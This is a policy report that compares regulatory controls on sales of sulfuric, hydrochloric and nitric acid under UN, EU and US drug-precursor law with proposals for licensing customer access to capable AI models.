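# Controls on sales of common industrial acids as a model for licensing access to AI

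## The three acids and the argument for licensing AI in the same way

Sulfuric, hydrochloric and nitric acid are strong mineral acids that factories around the world make and use in bulk. Governments monitor the trade in them, to differing degrees, because people who make illegal drugs or homemade explosives need some of the same chemicals, and a chemical weapons programme might too. Officials call the movement of a lawfully made product into unlawful use "diversion". Most rules against diversion place duties on sellers, who must find out who is buying, keep records, and alert the authorities if an order looks suspicious.

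Some people in AI policy want a company to check its customers in a similar way before letting them use its most capable models, or the computers on which others train such models. The published proposals borrow mainly from banking, where the law requires banks to identify their customers. Nobody seems to have worked out the comparison with acids in detail, although it is arguably closer. Bank checks are largely about where money came from, while sellers of acid and of AI access both have to judge what a buyer will do with the product.

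### What the acids are for

Sulfuric acid is by far the biggest business of the three. American plants make more of it each year than of any other chemical, according to the US Geological Survey (USGS) in *Sulfur Statistics and Information*, and analysts have long used a country's consumption of it as an indicator of industrial development. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), in *Sulfuric Acid Supply Chain* (2022), estimated that the United States consumed 25.6 million tonnes in 2019 and that phosphate fertilizer has historically taken 60 to 75 per cent. Chemical manufacturers, mines that leach metal from ore, and oil refineries take most of the rest. Steelworks also clean metal with it, and manufacturers use it to make car batteries, wood pulp and detergents.

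The USGS counts sulfur, not acid, so world acid production has to be estimated. The USGS survey *Sulfur* (Saloum, 2026) put world sulfur production in 2025 at an estimated 84 million tonnes, and reported that about 90 per cent of the sulfur Americans consumed was in the form of sulfuric acid. One tonne of sulfur makes about three tonnes of acid, according to Grant's article *A bull run* in the trade magazine *World Fertilizer*. If the American share holds elsewhere, the world makes roughly 225 million tonnes of acid a year. The same calculation for the United States alone gives about 25 million tonnes, close to the EPA's figure for 2019, so the method is probably not far off. China makes a large part of the world total. *Detailed Data on China's Sulphuric Acid Production in August* (2026), by the price-reporting firm Shanghai Metals Market, used official statistics to put Chinese production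 at 68.1 million tonnes for the first eight months of 2026, down 4.6 per cent on the year before.

The trade in hydrochloric acid is much smaller. EPA's *Hydrochloric Acid Supply Chain* (2022) estimates that the US consumed about 1.46 million tonnes in 2019. In 2011, treating oil and gas wells accounted for 30 per cent of US consumption, and steel cleaning and food processing for 19 per cent each. More than 90 per cent of the acid is a by-product of making other goods, such as solvents or the raw material for PVC plastic, so output depends on demand for those goods. A government could not restrict production of the acid without restricting production of those goods too.

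Most nitric acid goes into ammonium nitrate for fertilizer and for explosives used in mines and quarries. Producers of ferric sulfate, a water-treatment chemical, can also use it as an oxidant, according to EPA's *Ferric Sulfate Supply Chain* (2023).

At these volumes, large orders are normal. Mosaic, a fertilizer company, made about 10 million tonnes of sulfuric acid in 2019 and used most of it on its own sites, without any sale. The acid that is sold travels mainly in specialised railcars to suppliers who repackage and resell it. Copper mining also involves large volumes of acid. The Kansanshi operation in Zambia produced about 1.1 million tonnes in 2025, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *Sulphuric Acid Shortage* (2026).

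A sudden change in a customer's habits is also hard to interpret. Shanghai Metals Market's *China's Sulphuric Acid Production and Sulphur/Sulphuric Acid Imports & Exports* (2026) reports that conflict, export bans and shipping trouble sharply cut China's sulfur imports in the first half of 2026, and that its sulfuric acid exports practically halted in June. Jubilee Metals, a company in Zambia, reported that its acid costs rose by more than 200 per cent in the last quarter of its financial year. During such shortages an honest customer may double an order or rush to a new supplier, so a seller watching for odd behaviour would see a lot of it from honest customers.

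### The argument from acids to AI

The case for controlling a chemical at the point of sale goes roughly like this:

1. Certain dangerous projects need a particular input, and the people behind them cannot easily make it or do without it.
2. The input is an ordinary commercial product with a great many lawful users, so a ban would cost far too much.
3. The people behind the dangerous projects therefore have to get it, directly or indirectly, from the lawful trade, and the sellers in that trade are businesses that a government can find, inspect and fine.
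4. The government can oblige those sellers to identify their buyers and to look at what they order.
5. A buyer with a bad purpose will tend to stand out at that moment, because the identity is false, the business does not exist, or the order makes no sense for the business.
6. So the authorities can catch much of the misuse at the sale, while everyone else goes on buying.

The AI version of the argument replaces the acids with very capable models. Someone planning a serious cyberattack might want such a model's help, while nearly everyone else uses it for everyday tasks such as writing code or letters. Only a few companies make the strongest models, and they mostly run them on computers they control and sell access. That makes them a chokepoint, a stage of supply with so few sellers that a rule on them reaches most users. If hundreds of acid suppliers can check their customers, a handful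 of AI companies should be able to do so with less trouble.

The argument for licensing AI relies most on a chokepoint, which acid has never had much of, at least in the United States. The EPA counted 98 sites making sulfuric acid there and 94 making hydrochloric acid as of 2015. It also counted 119 certified suppliers of sulfuric acid for drinking-water treatment alone. So if controls on the acids have done any good, they did it without much of a chokepoint, which counts in favour of the argument for licensing AI.

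Step 1 looks weaker for AI than for acids. Someone who cannot buy acid has to find another physical supply, but someone whom an AI company turns away may be able to download an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can copy and run. Such models may be less capable than the best ones on sale but still capable enough for that person's purpose.

Step 5 is doubtful for both acids and AI because it assumes that a seller can learn something about a buyer's purpose from the order. A seller sending a railcar of acid to a fertilizer plant can infer some of this, since the seller can see the plant. An AI company learns almost nothing about purpose from a subscription alone, although it may learn a good deal from what the customer then asks the model to do.

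### The tools of sales control

Regulators combine a fairly small set of tools. The lightest is registration, which puts a seller or buyer on an official list, usually without a judgement on each sale. American firms that distribute, import or export red phosphorus, for example, must register with the Drug Enforcement Administration under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Records and Reports of Listed Chemicals and Certain Machines*. A licence is a heavier control, because a person must obtain it before selling, buying or using something. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148* (2019), on explosives precursors, allows for licences under which members of the public can buy certain chemicals at strengths otherwise off limits to them. "Licensing AI" could mean either a register in which the government records who is in the trade or a system in which an official decides, applicant by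 applicant, who may take part.

A threshold is the quantity, concentration or amount of computing above which a sale falls under a rule. The EU's threshold for nitric acid is 3 per cent by weight, and the American threshold for certain exports of sulfuric acid is 50 gallons. Fifty gallons of the concentrated acid weigh about a third of a tonne, so American consumption in 2019 was equivalent to more than 70 million such orders. A cumulative threshold applies to one buyer's combined orders over a period, which under the American rules is a calendar month. A seller with several branches must have a system for spotting customers who split purchases among its branches to stay under the limit.

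A know-your-customer (KYC) check requires a seller to establish who a buyer is and whether the stated business is real. The check can be modest. Under American rules that date from 1989, a seller of listed chemicals must verify the "existence and apparent validity" of a business that places an order, and may do this by looking in the telephone directory or asking the local Chamber of Commerce. An individual, or anyone paying cash, has to sign and show a driver's licence and one other form of identification. A check like this should expose an invented company, but the seller learns very little from it about what a real company will do with the goods.

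The end-use declaration, a buyer's signed statement of what the goods are for, is meant to fill that gap. The EU regulation includes a model form, on which the customer gives a name, proof of identity, company and trade, then lists each product with its amount, concentration and intended use. The signature also binds the customer to pass the goods on only to someone who makes a similar declaration, so in principle the duty applies to each later recipient. A buyer can still lie on the form, but doing so leaves a signed record that may help investigators later, and the need to sign may deter some people.

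If an order still looks abnormal, the seller files a suspicious-order report with the authorities. American sellers must report orally as early as they can, before the sale goes through if possible, and in writing within 15 days. The EU regulation requires a report within 24 hours. For international shipments, the exporting country also sends the importing country a pre-export notification before the goods leave.

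Chemists distinguish between a precursor, which becomes part of the final drug molecule, and an essential chemical, which a drug maker needs but which does not become part of it. The acids are essential chemicals, though laws often use "precursor" for both kinds of chemical.

### Which acid is on which list

Lists of watched chemicals cover the three acids very unevenly, even though all three are corrosive and used in some illicit process.

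| Acid | UN drug convention (1988) | US drug law | EU explosives law (2019) | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sulfuric | Table II | List II | Off limits to the public above 15%; licence possible up to 40% | On no schedule |
| Hydrochloric | Table II | List II | Not listed | On no schedule |
| Nitric | Not listed | Not listed | Off limits to the public above 3%; licence possible up to 10% | On no schedule |

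Sulfuric and hydrochloric acid appear in Table II of the UN convention against drug trafficking, alongside everyday solvents such as acetone and toluene. Nitric acid appears in neither of the convention's tables, as set out in the United Nations' *The International Drug Control Conventions* (2024). It is also missing from both American drug lists and from the 2025 edition of the International Narcotics Control Board's *Red List*, which customs and police officers use to identify the convention's chemicals.

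None of the three acids is on the Chemical Weapons Convention's three schedules of chemicals, including Schedule 3, which can cover chemicals that industry makes in large commercial quantities. *Scheduled chemicals and riot control agents* (2024), a guide from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the treaty, lists every entry. The acids' absence does not make it lawful to use them in producing a weapon. The schedules identify chemicals for declaration and inspection, and according to the OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* they "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons".

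Listing a chemical can also restrict it less than it seems to. Sulfuric and hydrochloric acid are both on the American List II, but the regulations exclude domestic sales and imports of the two acids in liquid form. The rules require no paperwork when an American steelworks buys liquid hydrochloric acid by the trainload. For the liquid acids, they control only exports to fourteen named destinations in Latin America.

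Each list seems to be based on one feared use, and has little to do with how dangerous the acid is to handle. Hydrochloric acid burns skin, for example, but it is in neither of the European explosives regulation's lists of chemicals. None of the four regimes controls acids in general. AI rules that followed this pattern would apply to particular capabilities that matter for a particular harm, and these regimes offer no precedent for a general licence to use AI.

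Two questions need answers before these controls can be applied to AI. The first is whom the seller must check. American drug law does not cover domestic buyers of the liquid acids, while the EU's explosives law restricts the general public more than firms. An AI rule might cover every user, only the businesses that build products on a model, or only people who want certain capabilities, and the cost would differ greatly among these options. The second question is what makes an order suspicious. American sellers must report an "extraordinary quantity", so they need to know what an ordinary quantity is. A supplier that has served the same steelworks for years probably knows this to within a railcar or two, but it is much less clear that an AI company knows anything comparable about its customers.

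## The 1988 UN drug convention and European Union law

Most national rules that treat acids as drug chemicals go back to one treaty, the UN Convention against Illicit Traffic in Narcotic Drugs and Psychotropic Substances. Governments adopted it in Vienna in December 1988, and nearly every country has since joined. Earlier treaties covered the drugs themselves, and Article 12 of the 1988 convention extended control to the chemicals used to make them. The drug-precursor laws of the European Union and the United States implement that article.

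### What Article 12 requires

The article requires governments to take "the measures they deem appropriate" to prevent diversion within their borders, and lets them choose whether to license makers and sellers. Its rules on international trade are stricter. For every chemical in the convention's two tables, a government must monitor imports and exports, make traders report suspicious orders, and seize a shipment when there is enough evidence that it is bound for an illegal laboratory. Exporters must name the chemical, the quantity and both parties on the shipping documents, which must be kept for at least two years.

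These duties are the same for Table I and Table II. For Table I goods, the exporting country must also notify the importing country before each shipment leaves, if the importing country asks. The treaty does not require this notice for Table II goods. An importing country can still ask for it, but an exporting government that sends it does so under its own laws or as a courtesy.

The Commission on Narcotic Drugs, a UN body of 53 governments, decides by a two-thirds majority which chemicals go into which table. The convention does not define what makes a chemical fit for Table I, so the Commission has to use its judgement. Before the vote, the International Narcotics Control Board (INCB), which monitors how countries carry out the drug treaties, assesses the chemical. It must consider how large and varied the lawful trade is, and how easily both lawful and unlawful users could switch to something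 else. Both considerations count against strict control of a cheap acid that is widely used in industry.

In April 1992 the Commission on Narcotic Drugs added ten chemicals to the tables. Hydrochloric and sulfuric acid went into Table II, along with two solvents and potassium permanganate. Listings in the tables normally extend to a chemical's salts, but the salts of these two acids are exempt. Without the exemption, table salt (a salt of hydrochloric acid) and gypsum (a salt of sulfuric acid) would count as drug chemicals. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Regulation* (2025), which list the chemicals a new EU law would cover, include the same exemption.

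In 2001 the Commission on Narcotic Drugs moved two other chemicals from Table II to Table I: potassium permanganate, a water-treatment chemical that cocaine producers also use, and acetic anhydride, an industrial chemical that heroin producers need. Traffickers had no equally good substitute for either, and few enough companies exported them that governments could realistically follow each consignment. Governments had already tried this with permanganate in Operation Purple, which began in 1999 and tracked individual shipments between participating countries. The move to Table I gave importing countries a treaty right to the kind of notice that the operation had depended on.

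The acids stayed in Table II. Even if only a small part of the world's sulfuric acid crosses a border, requiring a notice for each export would produce far more notices than anyone could check. A regulator who sorted AI capabilities the same way would reserve strict treatment for those with few suppliers, few lawful users and no good substitute. A general-purpose chatbot has none of these features, so it would get the lighter treatment.

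### One export, step by step

Suppose a chemical company in the Netherlands sells a tank container of hydrochloric acid to a firm in a country that has asked for notice of such shipments. The company must already be registered with its national authority. It then applies for an export authorisation, giving the names and addresses of the importer, any intermediary and the final recipient. The application also states the quantity, the route, the means of transport and the expected points of exit and entry.

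The Dutch authority sends these details to its counterpart in the importing country through PEN (pre-export notification) Online, a web system the INCB has run since 2006. The foreign authority can find out much more easily than the exporter whether the buyer has premises, holds any local licence it needs, and could plausibly use that much acid. Under current EU rules it has 15 working days to reply. If it objects, the Dutch authority can refuse the export. If it does not reply, the export can go ahead, so the procedure only works if someone in the importing country reads the message and checks the buyer.

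The Dutch authority must also refuse if the application is incomplete, or if it has reasonable grounds to think the details are false or to suspect that the acid will go to a drug laboratory. The authorisation is a four-part paper form with a patterned background that reveals any tampering. One copy is returned from the border to the issuing authority to confirm that the goods have left, and another travels with the goods to the importing country's authority. A company with a clean record that keeps sending the same chemical to the same buyer can get a single authorisation for 6 or 12 months of shipments.

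The notice system works best for rare chemicals. In March 2025, for example, it helped authorities stop a shipment of a fentanyl precursor. Hardly any company has a lawful use for such a chemical, so a single notice is enough to make an official ask who the buyer is and why it wants the chemical. Notices about hydrochloric acid all look alike, and nearly all of them concern shipments for lawful uses.

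### The acids in EU law today

The EU implements Article 12 through two regulations. Regulation 273/2004 covers trade inside the Union, and Regulation 111/2005 covers trade with the rest of the world. The European Commission sets details such as thresholds through delegated regulations. Both regulations sort chemicals into categories. Category 1 holds the chemicals that form the core of a drug molecule, and anyone who trades in them needs a licence. Acetic anhydride and potassium permanganate are in Category 2, and anyone who trades in Category 2 chemicals has to register. Sulfuric and hydrochloric acid are in Category 3, which covers bulk chemicals with widespread lawful uses, together with the solvents acetone, toluene, ethyl ether and methyl ethyl ketone.

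A company that exports a Category 3 chemical from the Union must register with its national authority unless its exports of that chemical in the previous calendar year stayed within a threshold. For each of the two acids the threshold is 100 kilograms, which is about 54 litres of concentrated sulfuric acid, so practically every commercial exporter exceeds it. The American monthly threshold is more than three times as large. The EU threshold applies to a seller's total exports to all buyers, so it separates chemical exporters from laboratories posting a few bottles abroad but does not show whether a particular buyer is honest.

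Exporters of the acids need an authorisation for a shipment only if the EU has to send the destination country a pre-export notification. The EU has to notify countries that have a precursor agreement with it and countries that have asked to receive notifications. A tanker of acid can leave for any other country without a decision by a drug-control official.

EU drug law places almost no controls on sales of the acids within the Union. A firm in Rotterdam that sells hydrochloric acid to a firm in Munich needs no licence, registration or end-use declaration from the buyer. Drug law only requires it to report suspicious orders, though EU explosives law separately restricts what members of the public can buy. The European Commission acknowledges that its count of companies in the trade, about 4,000 in 2023, is too low, because companies that sell Category 3 chemicals only within the Union do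 not have to register.

These rules reflect an old assumption that Europe makes the chemicals and other continents make the drugs, which has become less accurate. The INCB's *Precursors* (2025), the Board's annual report on drug chemicals, describes secret cocaine laboratories in western Europe as well as South America. Export controls cannot stop acid from reaching a laboratory in the same country or elsewhere in the Union. The main safeguard is then suspicious-order reports, which depend on sellers who have no legal duty to know much about their customers.

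### Designer precursors

Customer checks also fail when the chemical never passes through a lawful seller. A designer precursor is a close chemical relative of a controlled precursor, made to get round the controls, and it usually has no recognised lawful use. According to the European Commission, such chemicals rarely enter legitimate supply chains. A law that relies on lawful sellers to notice dishonest customers will therefore mostly miss them.

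Chemicals outside international control seem to be a large part of the problem. Governments share reports of seizures, thefts and stopped shipments through a platform that the INCB runs. In the year to November 2024, the reports covered more than 500 incidents and 147 different chemicals, of which less than 15 per cent (at most 22) were under international control. That percentage is based on the number of chemicals, not their weight, so a few common ones could still make up most of the volume. Some of the uncontrolled chemicals are ordinary industrial ones. The INCB cautions that seizure data partly reflect how hard each country is looking.

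Bąkowski (2026), in *Proposed EU regulation on drug precursors*, a short note for the European Parliament's research service, attributes the difficulties of the present EU system to its reliance on listing individual substances. The EU's own 2020 evaluation had reached a similar view, finding that whenever a chemical is listed, criminals can alter the molecule slightly to make a new one, often in less time than the EU needs to add a chemical to the list.

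In the most recent listing, the European Union Drugs Agency assessed a group of precursors during 2025, and on 9 February 2026 the European Commission adopted *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/314* (2026) to control nine of them. Eight are used to make four synthetic stimulants of the cathinone family, and the ninth is used to make amphetamine (EUDA, 2026). The controls applied only from 18 September 2026, more than seven months after adoption. That may be reasonable notice for a company that has to check its catalogue, but it also gives a laboratory plenty of time to change its recipe.

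One response is to list whole families of related chemicals, including ones that nobody has yet made. The United States, Canada, Mexico, Argentina and recently China have extended their controls to families or derivatives of controlled precursors, and since March 2024 the UN commission has been moving toward doing the same. Another response is a second, voluntary notification system, PEN Online Light, which the INCB runs for chemicals that are outside the tables but that drug makers are known to use. Through it, 66 importing governments now regularly receive notices.

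Listing chemicals by family makes compliance harder for lawful firms, because someone with chemical knowledge must decide whether a product belongs to the family. Companies that the European Commission consulted accepted measures against designer precursors but wanted every banned chemical to have a clear identifier, ideally a registry number that software can search for. AI regulators would face a similar choice. A rule that names models or sets an exact computing threshold is easy to apply, but a developer can build a model that falls just outside it. Rules based on what a model can do are harder to evade, though someone has to test the model to find out whether they apply.

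The acids have no designer replacements of this kind. Presumably nobody has needed them, since drug makers in most places can get ordinary acid fairly easily.

### The European Commission's proposal

On 3 December 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing both regulations with a single one. The *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), COM(2025) 747, aims to strengthen action against designer precursors and reduce paperwork for everyone else, and these aims are in tension.

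Designer precursors would become the new Category 3, and the law would ban them except for research. A laboratory could use a small quantity after notifying the authorities, but would need a licence for more. The Commission could add groups of substances, each defined by a base molecule and a limited set of changes to it.

The acids would move to a new Category 2, which also includes acetic anhydride and potassium permanganate. The higher category does not impose heavier duties on exporters.

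| Duty of an acid seller | Current law (Category 3) | Proposal (new Category 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Selling inside the Union | Report suspicious orders | Report suspicious orders and keep records of sales |
| Registering to export | Required above 100 kg a year; an authority grants the registration | The company enters its own details and can start at once |
| Permission for an export | Only for destinations that receive notifications | The same at first; later, a declared maximum quantity valid for 180 days |
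| Waiting for the importing country's reply | 15 working days | No waiting period |

The change from permission to declared quantities is the most interesting part for AI licensing. A company would declare the maximum it expects to export over 180 days, and a central computer system linked to customs would check its shipments against that total. In effect, each company would set its own threshold. This might suit AI better than a single limit for everyone, since one customer's normal use may be a thousand times another's. A dishonest company could declare an inflated figure from the start, and the authority would have to notice that the figure made no sense.

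Dropping the waiting period weakens the only step in which someone near the buyer checks the order. Importing countries would still receive the notice and could object, but the shipment might already be at sea.

The Commission estimated in its impact assessment, summarised in the proposal's explanatory memorandum, that simpler procedures would save about €25.3 million a year. That would be roughly €6,300 for each of the 4,000 or so companies on record, though part of the saving would go to public authorities. Enforcement costs would rise by about 10 per cent, and companies would spend a one-off €7.7 million making sure they do not sell any newly banned chemical. Building and staffing the computer systems for internal and external trade would cost up to about €25.5 million, roughly one year's saving.

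The European Commission expects the new law to reduce the supply of precursors to drug makers, but its memorandum does not estimate how much diversion takes place or how much the present controls prevent. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which reviews the Commission's impact assessments, approved the one for this law in June 2025. The Board's comments led the Commission to explain better why removing some measures would not increase the risks. Outsiders cannot easily check this explanation, because the Commission has withheld the document accompanying its 2020 evaluation for security reasons.

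The Commission considered a stricter option that would have increased controls on existing categories to give authorities a better view of lawful trade in every listed chemical. It concluded that this would deliver largely the same results at a higher cost. So after two decades of running these rules, the Commission does not think closer monitoring of lawful trade in bulk chemicals is worth the money. It published no numbers to support this judgement, but it has the best access to the data, and its view counts against extensive reporting requirements for ordinary AI customers.

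The proposal moved fairly quickly through 2026. The European Economic and Social Committee, an advisory body of employers, trade unions and civil-society groups, adopted its opinion on 29 April by 195 votes with one abstention, according to the minutes published by EESC (2026). In early November two committees of the European Parliament backed the draft by 85 votes to four. As The Brussels Times' *EU pushes tougher chemical rules to combat drug precursors in online trade* (2026) reported, the committees wanted more than the Commission had proposed:

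- Suppliers of some higher-risk chemicals would have to register above certain quantities even if they never export.
- Online marketplaces would have to verify a seller's authorisation before a listing goes live.
- Member states could temporarily restrict a new substance that poses a serious or imminent threat, while the EU considers wider action.

The registration duty is probably aimed at chemicals such as acetic anhydride, whose sellers must now register in the Union but would no longer have to under the Commission's text. It is less likely to cover the acids, since the Commission most wanted to reduce paperwork for those. The marketplace duty is the closer parallel for AI, because it puts the check on an intermediary that many small sellers share. That gives regulators something like a chokepoint, which the trade otherwise lacks.

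The Council, which represents the member states' governments, agreed its negotiating position on 4 November (Cuomo, *Consiglio UE*, 2026). Negotiators for the Parliament and the Council reached a deal in early December, according to 24 Orë's *BE-ja shtrëngon kontrollet mbi kimikatet që prodhojnë drogë, ndalohen prekursorët ‘dizajner’* (2026), an Albanian news report that mentions stricter rules and a ban on designer precursors. Both institutions still have to adopt the text formally. Under the Commission's draft, the new rules would apply three years after adoption, so the current Category 3 regime will probably govern the acids until about 2030.

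## The US rule on exports of hydrochloric and sulfuric acid

American drug law covers fewer acid exports than European law. The EU makes exporters register if they export more than a small amount a year, whatever the destination. The American list has only 14 destinations, which are Panama and all of mainland South America, including French Guiana, but not Mexico.

The list of destinations is this short because the United States was worried about cocaine. In December 1991 the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) proposed listing both acids, four months before the UN commission added them to its tables. The stated purpose of the final rule (Federal Register, 1992), which took effect that October, was to control exports to "cocaine producing areas". The destinations are the same as those in DEA's *Listed Chemicals; Proposed Establishment of Thresholds for Iodine and Hydrochloric Gas* (1997),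 so the list is at least nearly 30 years old.

### Which sales count

Almost every duty in Part 1310 of the Code of Federal Regulations applies only to a "regulated transaction". For any other sale, the seller has no duty under that part to identify the buyer, keep a record or report a suspicion. The definition leaves out domestic sales and imports of the liquid acids, so they aren't controlled within the US. For exports to the 14 destinations, the 50-gallon monthly threshold determines whether a sale is a regulated transaction.

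According to DEA's *Listed Chemicals; Final Establishment of Thresholds for Iodine and Hydrochloric Gas* (2000), the sale that brings a buyer's monthly total of a chemical up to the threshold is regulated. Every later sale of that chemical to the same buyer that month is regulated too.

The 50-gallon threshold is a volume, so 50 gallons of weak acid appear to count the same as 50 gallons of strong acid. A seller cannot avoid the rule by adding water because, under *Exempt chemical mixtures* in the eCFR (the online edition of the federal regulations), acid in water does not qualify as a mixture. The threshold is crude, but a shipping clerk can apply it from the order form. A threshold on computing time would be similarly easy to apply, but it would measure only how much a customer bought, not what the customer could do with it.

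### What the exporter has to do

Once the rule covers a shipment, the exporter must establish who the buyer is. If the buyer is a foreign firm, the exporter must make a "good faith inquiry". It can look the firm up in a telephone listing or a chemical trade directory, or ask one of its own subsidiaries abroad or the commercial attaché at the destination country's embassy. It can also accept official documents from the buyer, but this seems the weakest option because a dishonest buyer can choose which documents to send.

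For a new business customer, the seller also has to record who at the firm may place orders, and keep that person's signature, password or other identification on file. It may ship only orders placed by someone on that record. For electronic orders, a password or identification number is enough. AI companies already identify business customers in much this way, through account credentials. In both cases, the seller learns which account placed the order but has to trust that the right person was using it.

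Sellers must treat any export to an individual or for cash as suspect from the start. They must obtain clear proof of identity, such as passport details and a photograph, or face possible penalties.

The paperwork is fairly light. A seller must keep a record of each regulated sale for two years, with the parties' names and contact details, the date, the quantity, the method of delivery and the type of identification the buyer used. Ordinary business records are enough if they contain all this and the seller can find them quickly when a DEA inspector asks.

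Sellers must use their judgement to decide which sales to report as suspicious. They must report an extraordinary quantity, an unusual method of payment or delivery, or anything else that makes them suspect illegal use, and give the reason for their suspicion. The duty covers only regulated sales, so an American supplier does not have to tell DEA about even a highly implausible domestic order for liquid acid.

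DEA can also give a seller the description of a particular person. If that person places an order, the seller must report it and cannot complete the sale unless DEA approves. The agency makes the judgement, using intelligence that the seller does not have. Because nobody needs to know what a normal order looks like, this tool might carry over to AI more easily than the duty to spot odd quantities, provided that the company can reliably find out its customers' real names.

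Sellers must also report unusual losses. An exporter must report any acid that goes missing on the way to the port before a customs officer releases the shipment.

### Notice to DEA before the acid leaves

Part 1313 of the regulations, the eCFR's *Importation and Exportation of List I and List II Chemicals*, also requires exporters to file a declaration, DEA Form 486, at least 15 days before customs releases the shipment. The declaration covers the buyer, any intermediaries, the quantity and the ports, and must include a copy of the buyer's permit, licence or registration from its own government.

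DEA assigns a number to each completed declaration, and the exporter cannot ship without one. The number is a receipt and does not mean DEA has approved the buyer. If DEA has evidence that the acid may go to a drug laboratory, it can suspend the shipment, and the exporter can ask for a hearing. Otherwise the shipment goes ahead after the 15 days. Within 30 days after customs releases the shipment, the exporter reports the quantity exported.

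Exporters need to give only three business days' notice, instead of 15 days, for shipments to regular customers. They have to document the relationship, including how long it has lasted and how many sales there were in the past year. But a foreign buyer normally qualifies as a regular customer as soon as the first 15-day period has passed without an objection from DEA. One shipment without problems is little evidence about the next, and DEA may have allowed the first only because it had no information about the buyer.

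DEA ran into the limits of this system in Colombia. Its *Export of Chemicals From the United States to Colombia; Policy Statement* (1996) reports that sales of American solvents there rose 57 per cent between 1990 and 1995, mostly on the basis of Colombian import permits. The agency had stopped trusting those permits because of corruption in the Colombian government. It had also concluded that knowing the importer was of little use, since importers resold large quantities inside the country.

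DEA withdrew regular-customer status from Colombian importers of five solvents and potassium permanganate, and announced that it would suspend shipments unless someone could prove the final use was lawful. It would ask for the identity of every distributor and user in the supply chain, and whether the type and quantity of the chemical suited the nature and size of each end user's business. This is a much harder test than whether the buyer exists. DEA did not include the acids on the list and gave no reason in its statement for leaving them out.

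Many AI customers are in the importer's position, because they build a model into their own products and so pass it on to people the developer never meets. A developer that checks only these customers is doing roughly what American exporters did in Colombia before 1996.

### No registration, but a yearly production report

Acid sellers do not have to register with DEA. The eCFR's *Persons required to register* applies the requirement to companies that make, import, distribute or export List I chemicals, most of which are closer to the finished drug. These companies must register every year, with an application fee of $3,699 for manufacturers and $1,850 for the others. The requirement dates from a 1993 law that also renamed "precursor" chemicals List I and "essential" chemicals List II, according to a DEA proposal in the Federal Register (1994). Because DEA can refuse an application, this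 registration is closer to a licence than its name suggests.

Bulk manufacturers of the acids have one nationwide duty, which applies to all listed chemicals. They must tell DEA each year how much they made, how much they used themselves and how much they have in stock. Companies that make a chemical purely for their own use are exempt. Three comments on the proposed rule requested exemptions for the acids on the ground that only exports to certain countries were regulated. In *Manufacturer Reporting* (1996), DEA refused because both acids are in the UN tables and it wanted totals to pass on to the International Narcotics Control Board. DEA expected the rule to affect only about 210 manufacturers across all listed chemicals, and it accepted copies of reports that companies already filed elsewhere.

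DEA receives figures on how much acid American companies make for sale, but under the drug rules it gets no information about who buys the acid in the United States. An AI regulator could similarly ask developers for total usage without asking about individual customers. These figures would show how big the lawful market is but would not help find a particular misuser.

### Hydrogen chloride gas

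Hydrochloric acid is a solution of hydrogen chloride, a gas, in water. DEA lists the gas and the acid under one code number. Domestic sales of both were free of drug controls until 1996, when Congress passed a law against methamphetamine that controlled domestic sales of the gas but not the acid. DEA's *List I and II Regulated Chemicals* (2025) therefore gives hydrochloric acid two dates of control, 1992 for the chemical as a whole and 1996 for the gas.

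The 1996 law set no threshold for the gas, so every domestic sale was regulated immediately, even of the smallest cylinder. In 1997 DEA proposed a threshold of zero. It reported that ordinary sales usually ran to thousands of pounds, for cotton processing, electronics, pharmaceuticals and other chemical manufacture. The cylinders that agents found at illegal laboratories were far smaller. Any threshold below the size of an ordinary industrial sale would have exempted the small sales DEA was worried about and done almost nothing for industry.

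One company or trade body asked DEA for a five-pound threshold instead of zero. DEA refused, saying that smaller containers had turned up at methamphetamine laboratories and that some distributors sold chemicals "for research" without caring what happened to them. The burden of a zero threshold falls mainly on honest research and testing laboratories, which also buy single cylinders. DEA thought this burden was small because their suppliers' normal business records would usually be enough.

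Another comment questioned whether the control was worthwhile, since drug makers could produce hydrogen chloride gas themselves. DEA agreed that they could, but replied that the commercial product was common at the laboratories it raided and that removing a ready supply was still useful. That argument would hold if enough drug makers were unwilling or unable to make their own gas, which is a question for the studies of drug markets. The same disagreement comes up over open-weight AI models.

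The zero threshold also caused problems of definition. Some gas always collects above the liquid in a container of hydrochloric acid, and an "empty" gas cylinder always holds some gas. Read literally, the rule would have covered every drum of acid and every returned cylinder, so DEA had to state that neither counted. Anyone who writes an AI rule covering "any" amount of a dangerous capability can expect similar questions, because most general models probably have a trace of it.

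### Why the largest gas deliveries are exempt

Three comments described much larger deliveries of gas by rail, tank truck and pipeline, and DEA agreed that these should be exempt. Its final rule exempts domestic deliveries of 12,000 pounds or more (about 5.4 tonnes) in a single container, and all domestic deliveries by pipeline. DEA first adopted these exemptions as interim measures and invited further comments. Its *Listed Chemicals; Establishment of Non-Regulated Transactions in Anhydrous Hydrogen Chloride* (2001) confirmed them.

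DEA gave several reasons for the container exemption. Tank trucks hold roughly 12,000 to 30,000 pounds and rail cars average about 135,000, and unloading either takes special equipment and engineering skill. Distributors who sell in these quantities know their customers and track their shipments. DEA considered pipelines even safer because they run underground or on overhead racks, at high pressure, and are obviously dangerous to tap.

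DEA based the exemption on the net weight in a single container. Exempting anything sold as "refrigerated liquid", the carriers' name for this bulk product, would have been simplest. But only the size of the vessel reliably distinguished the liquid from the ordinary product, and DEA feared that dishonest sellers would put the label on smaller containers. Under the weight rule, an order of many smaller cylinders stays regulated even if their combined weight is above 12,000 pounds.

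The exemption therefore uses container size as evidence that the customer has an industrial site. Nobody can receive a tank truck of hydrogen chloride without one, and a site is expensive and easy for the supplier to see. DEA has taken the same approach to gamma-butyrolactone, an industrial solvent that is also a List I chemical, by exempting single containers of 4,000 kilograms or more.

The exemption for bulk deliveries of hydrogen chloride gas is the part of the American rule that conflicts most with the usual approach to AI thresholds, under which more computing means more scrutiny. When industry buys a chemical by the truckload, small purchases are the ambiguous ones. The same may be true of some AI services, where a large corporate customer with a contract and a security team could be less worrying than a new account making a few requests. But the exemption works for gas because bulk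 delivery is physically demanding, while heavy use of an AI model requires only money and some software. An AI rule that exempted the biggest customers would need some other proof that they are who they appear to be, such as a site visit or a long trading history.

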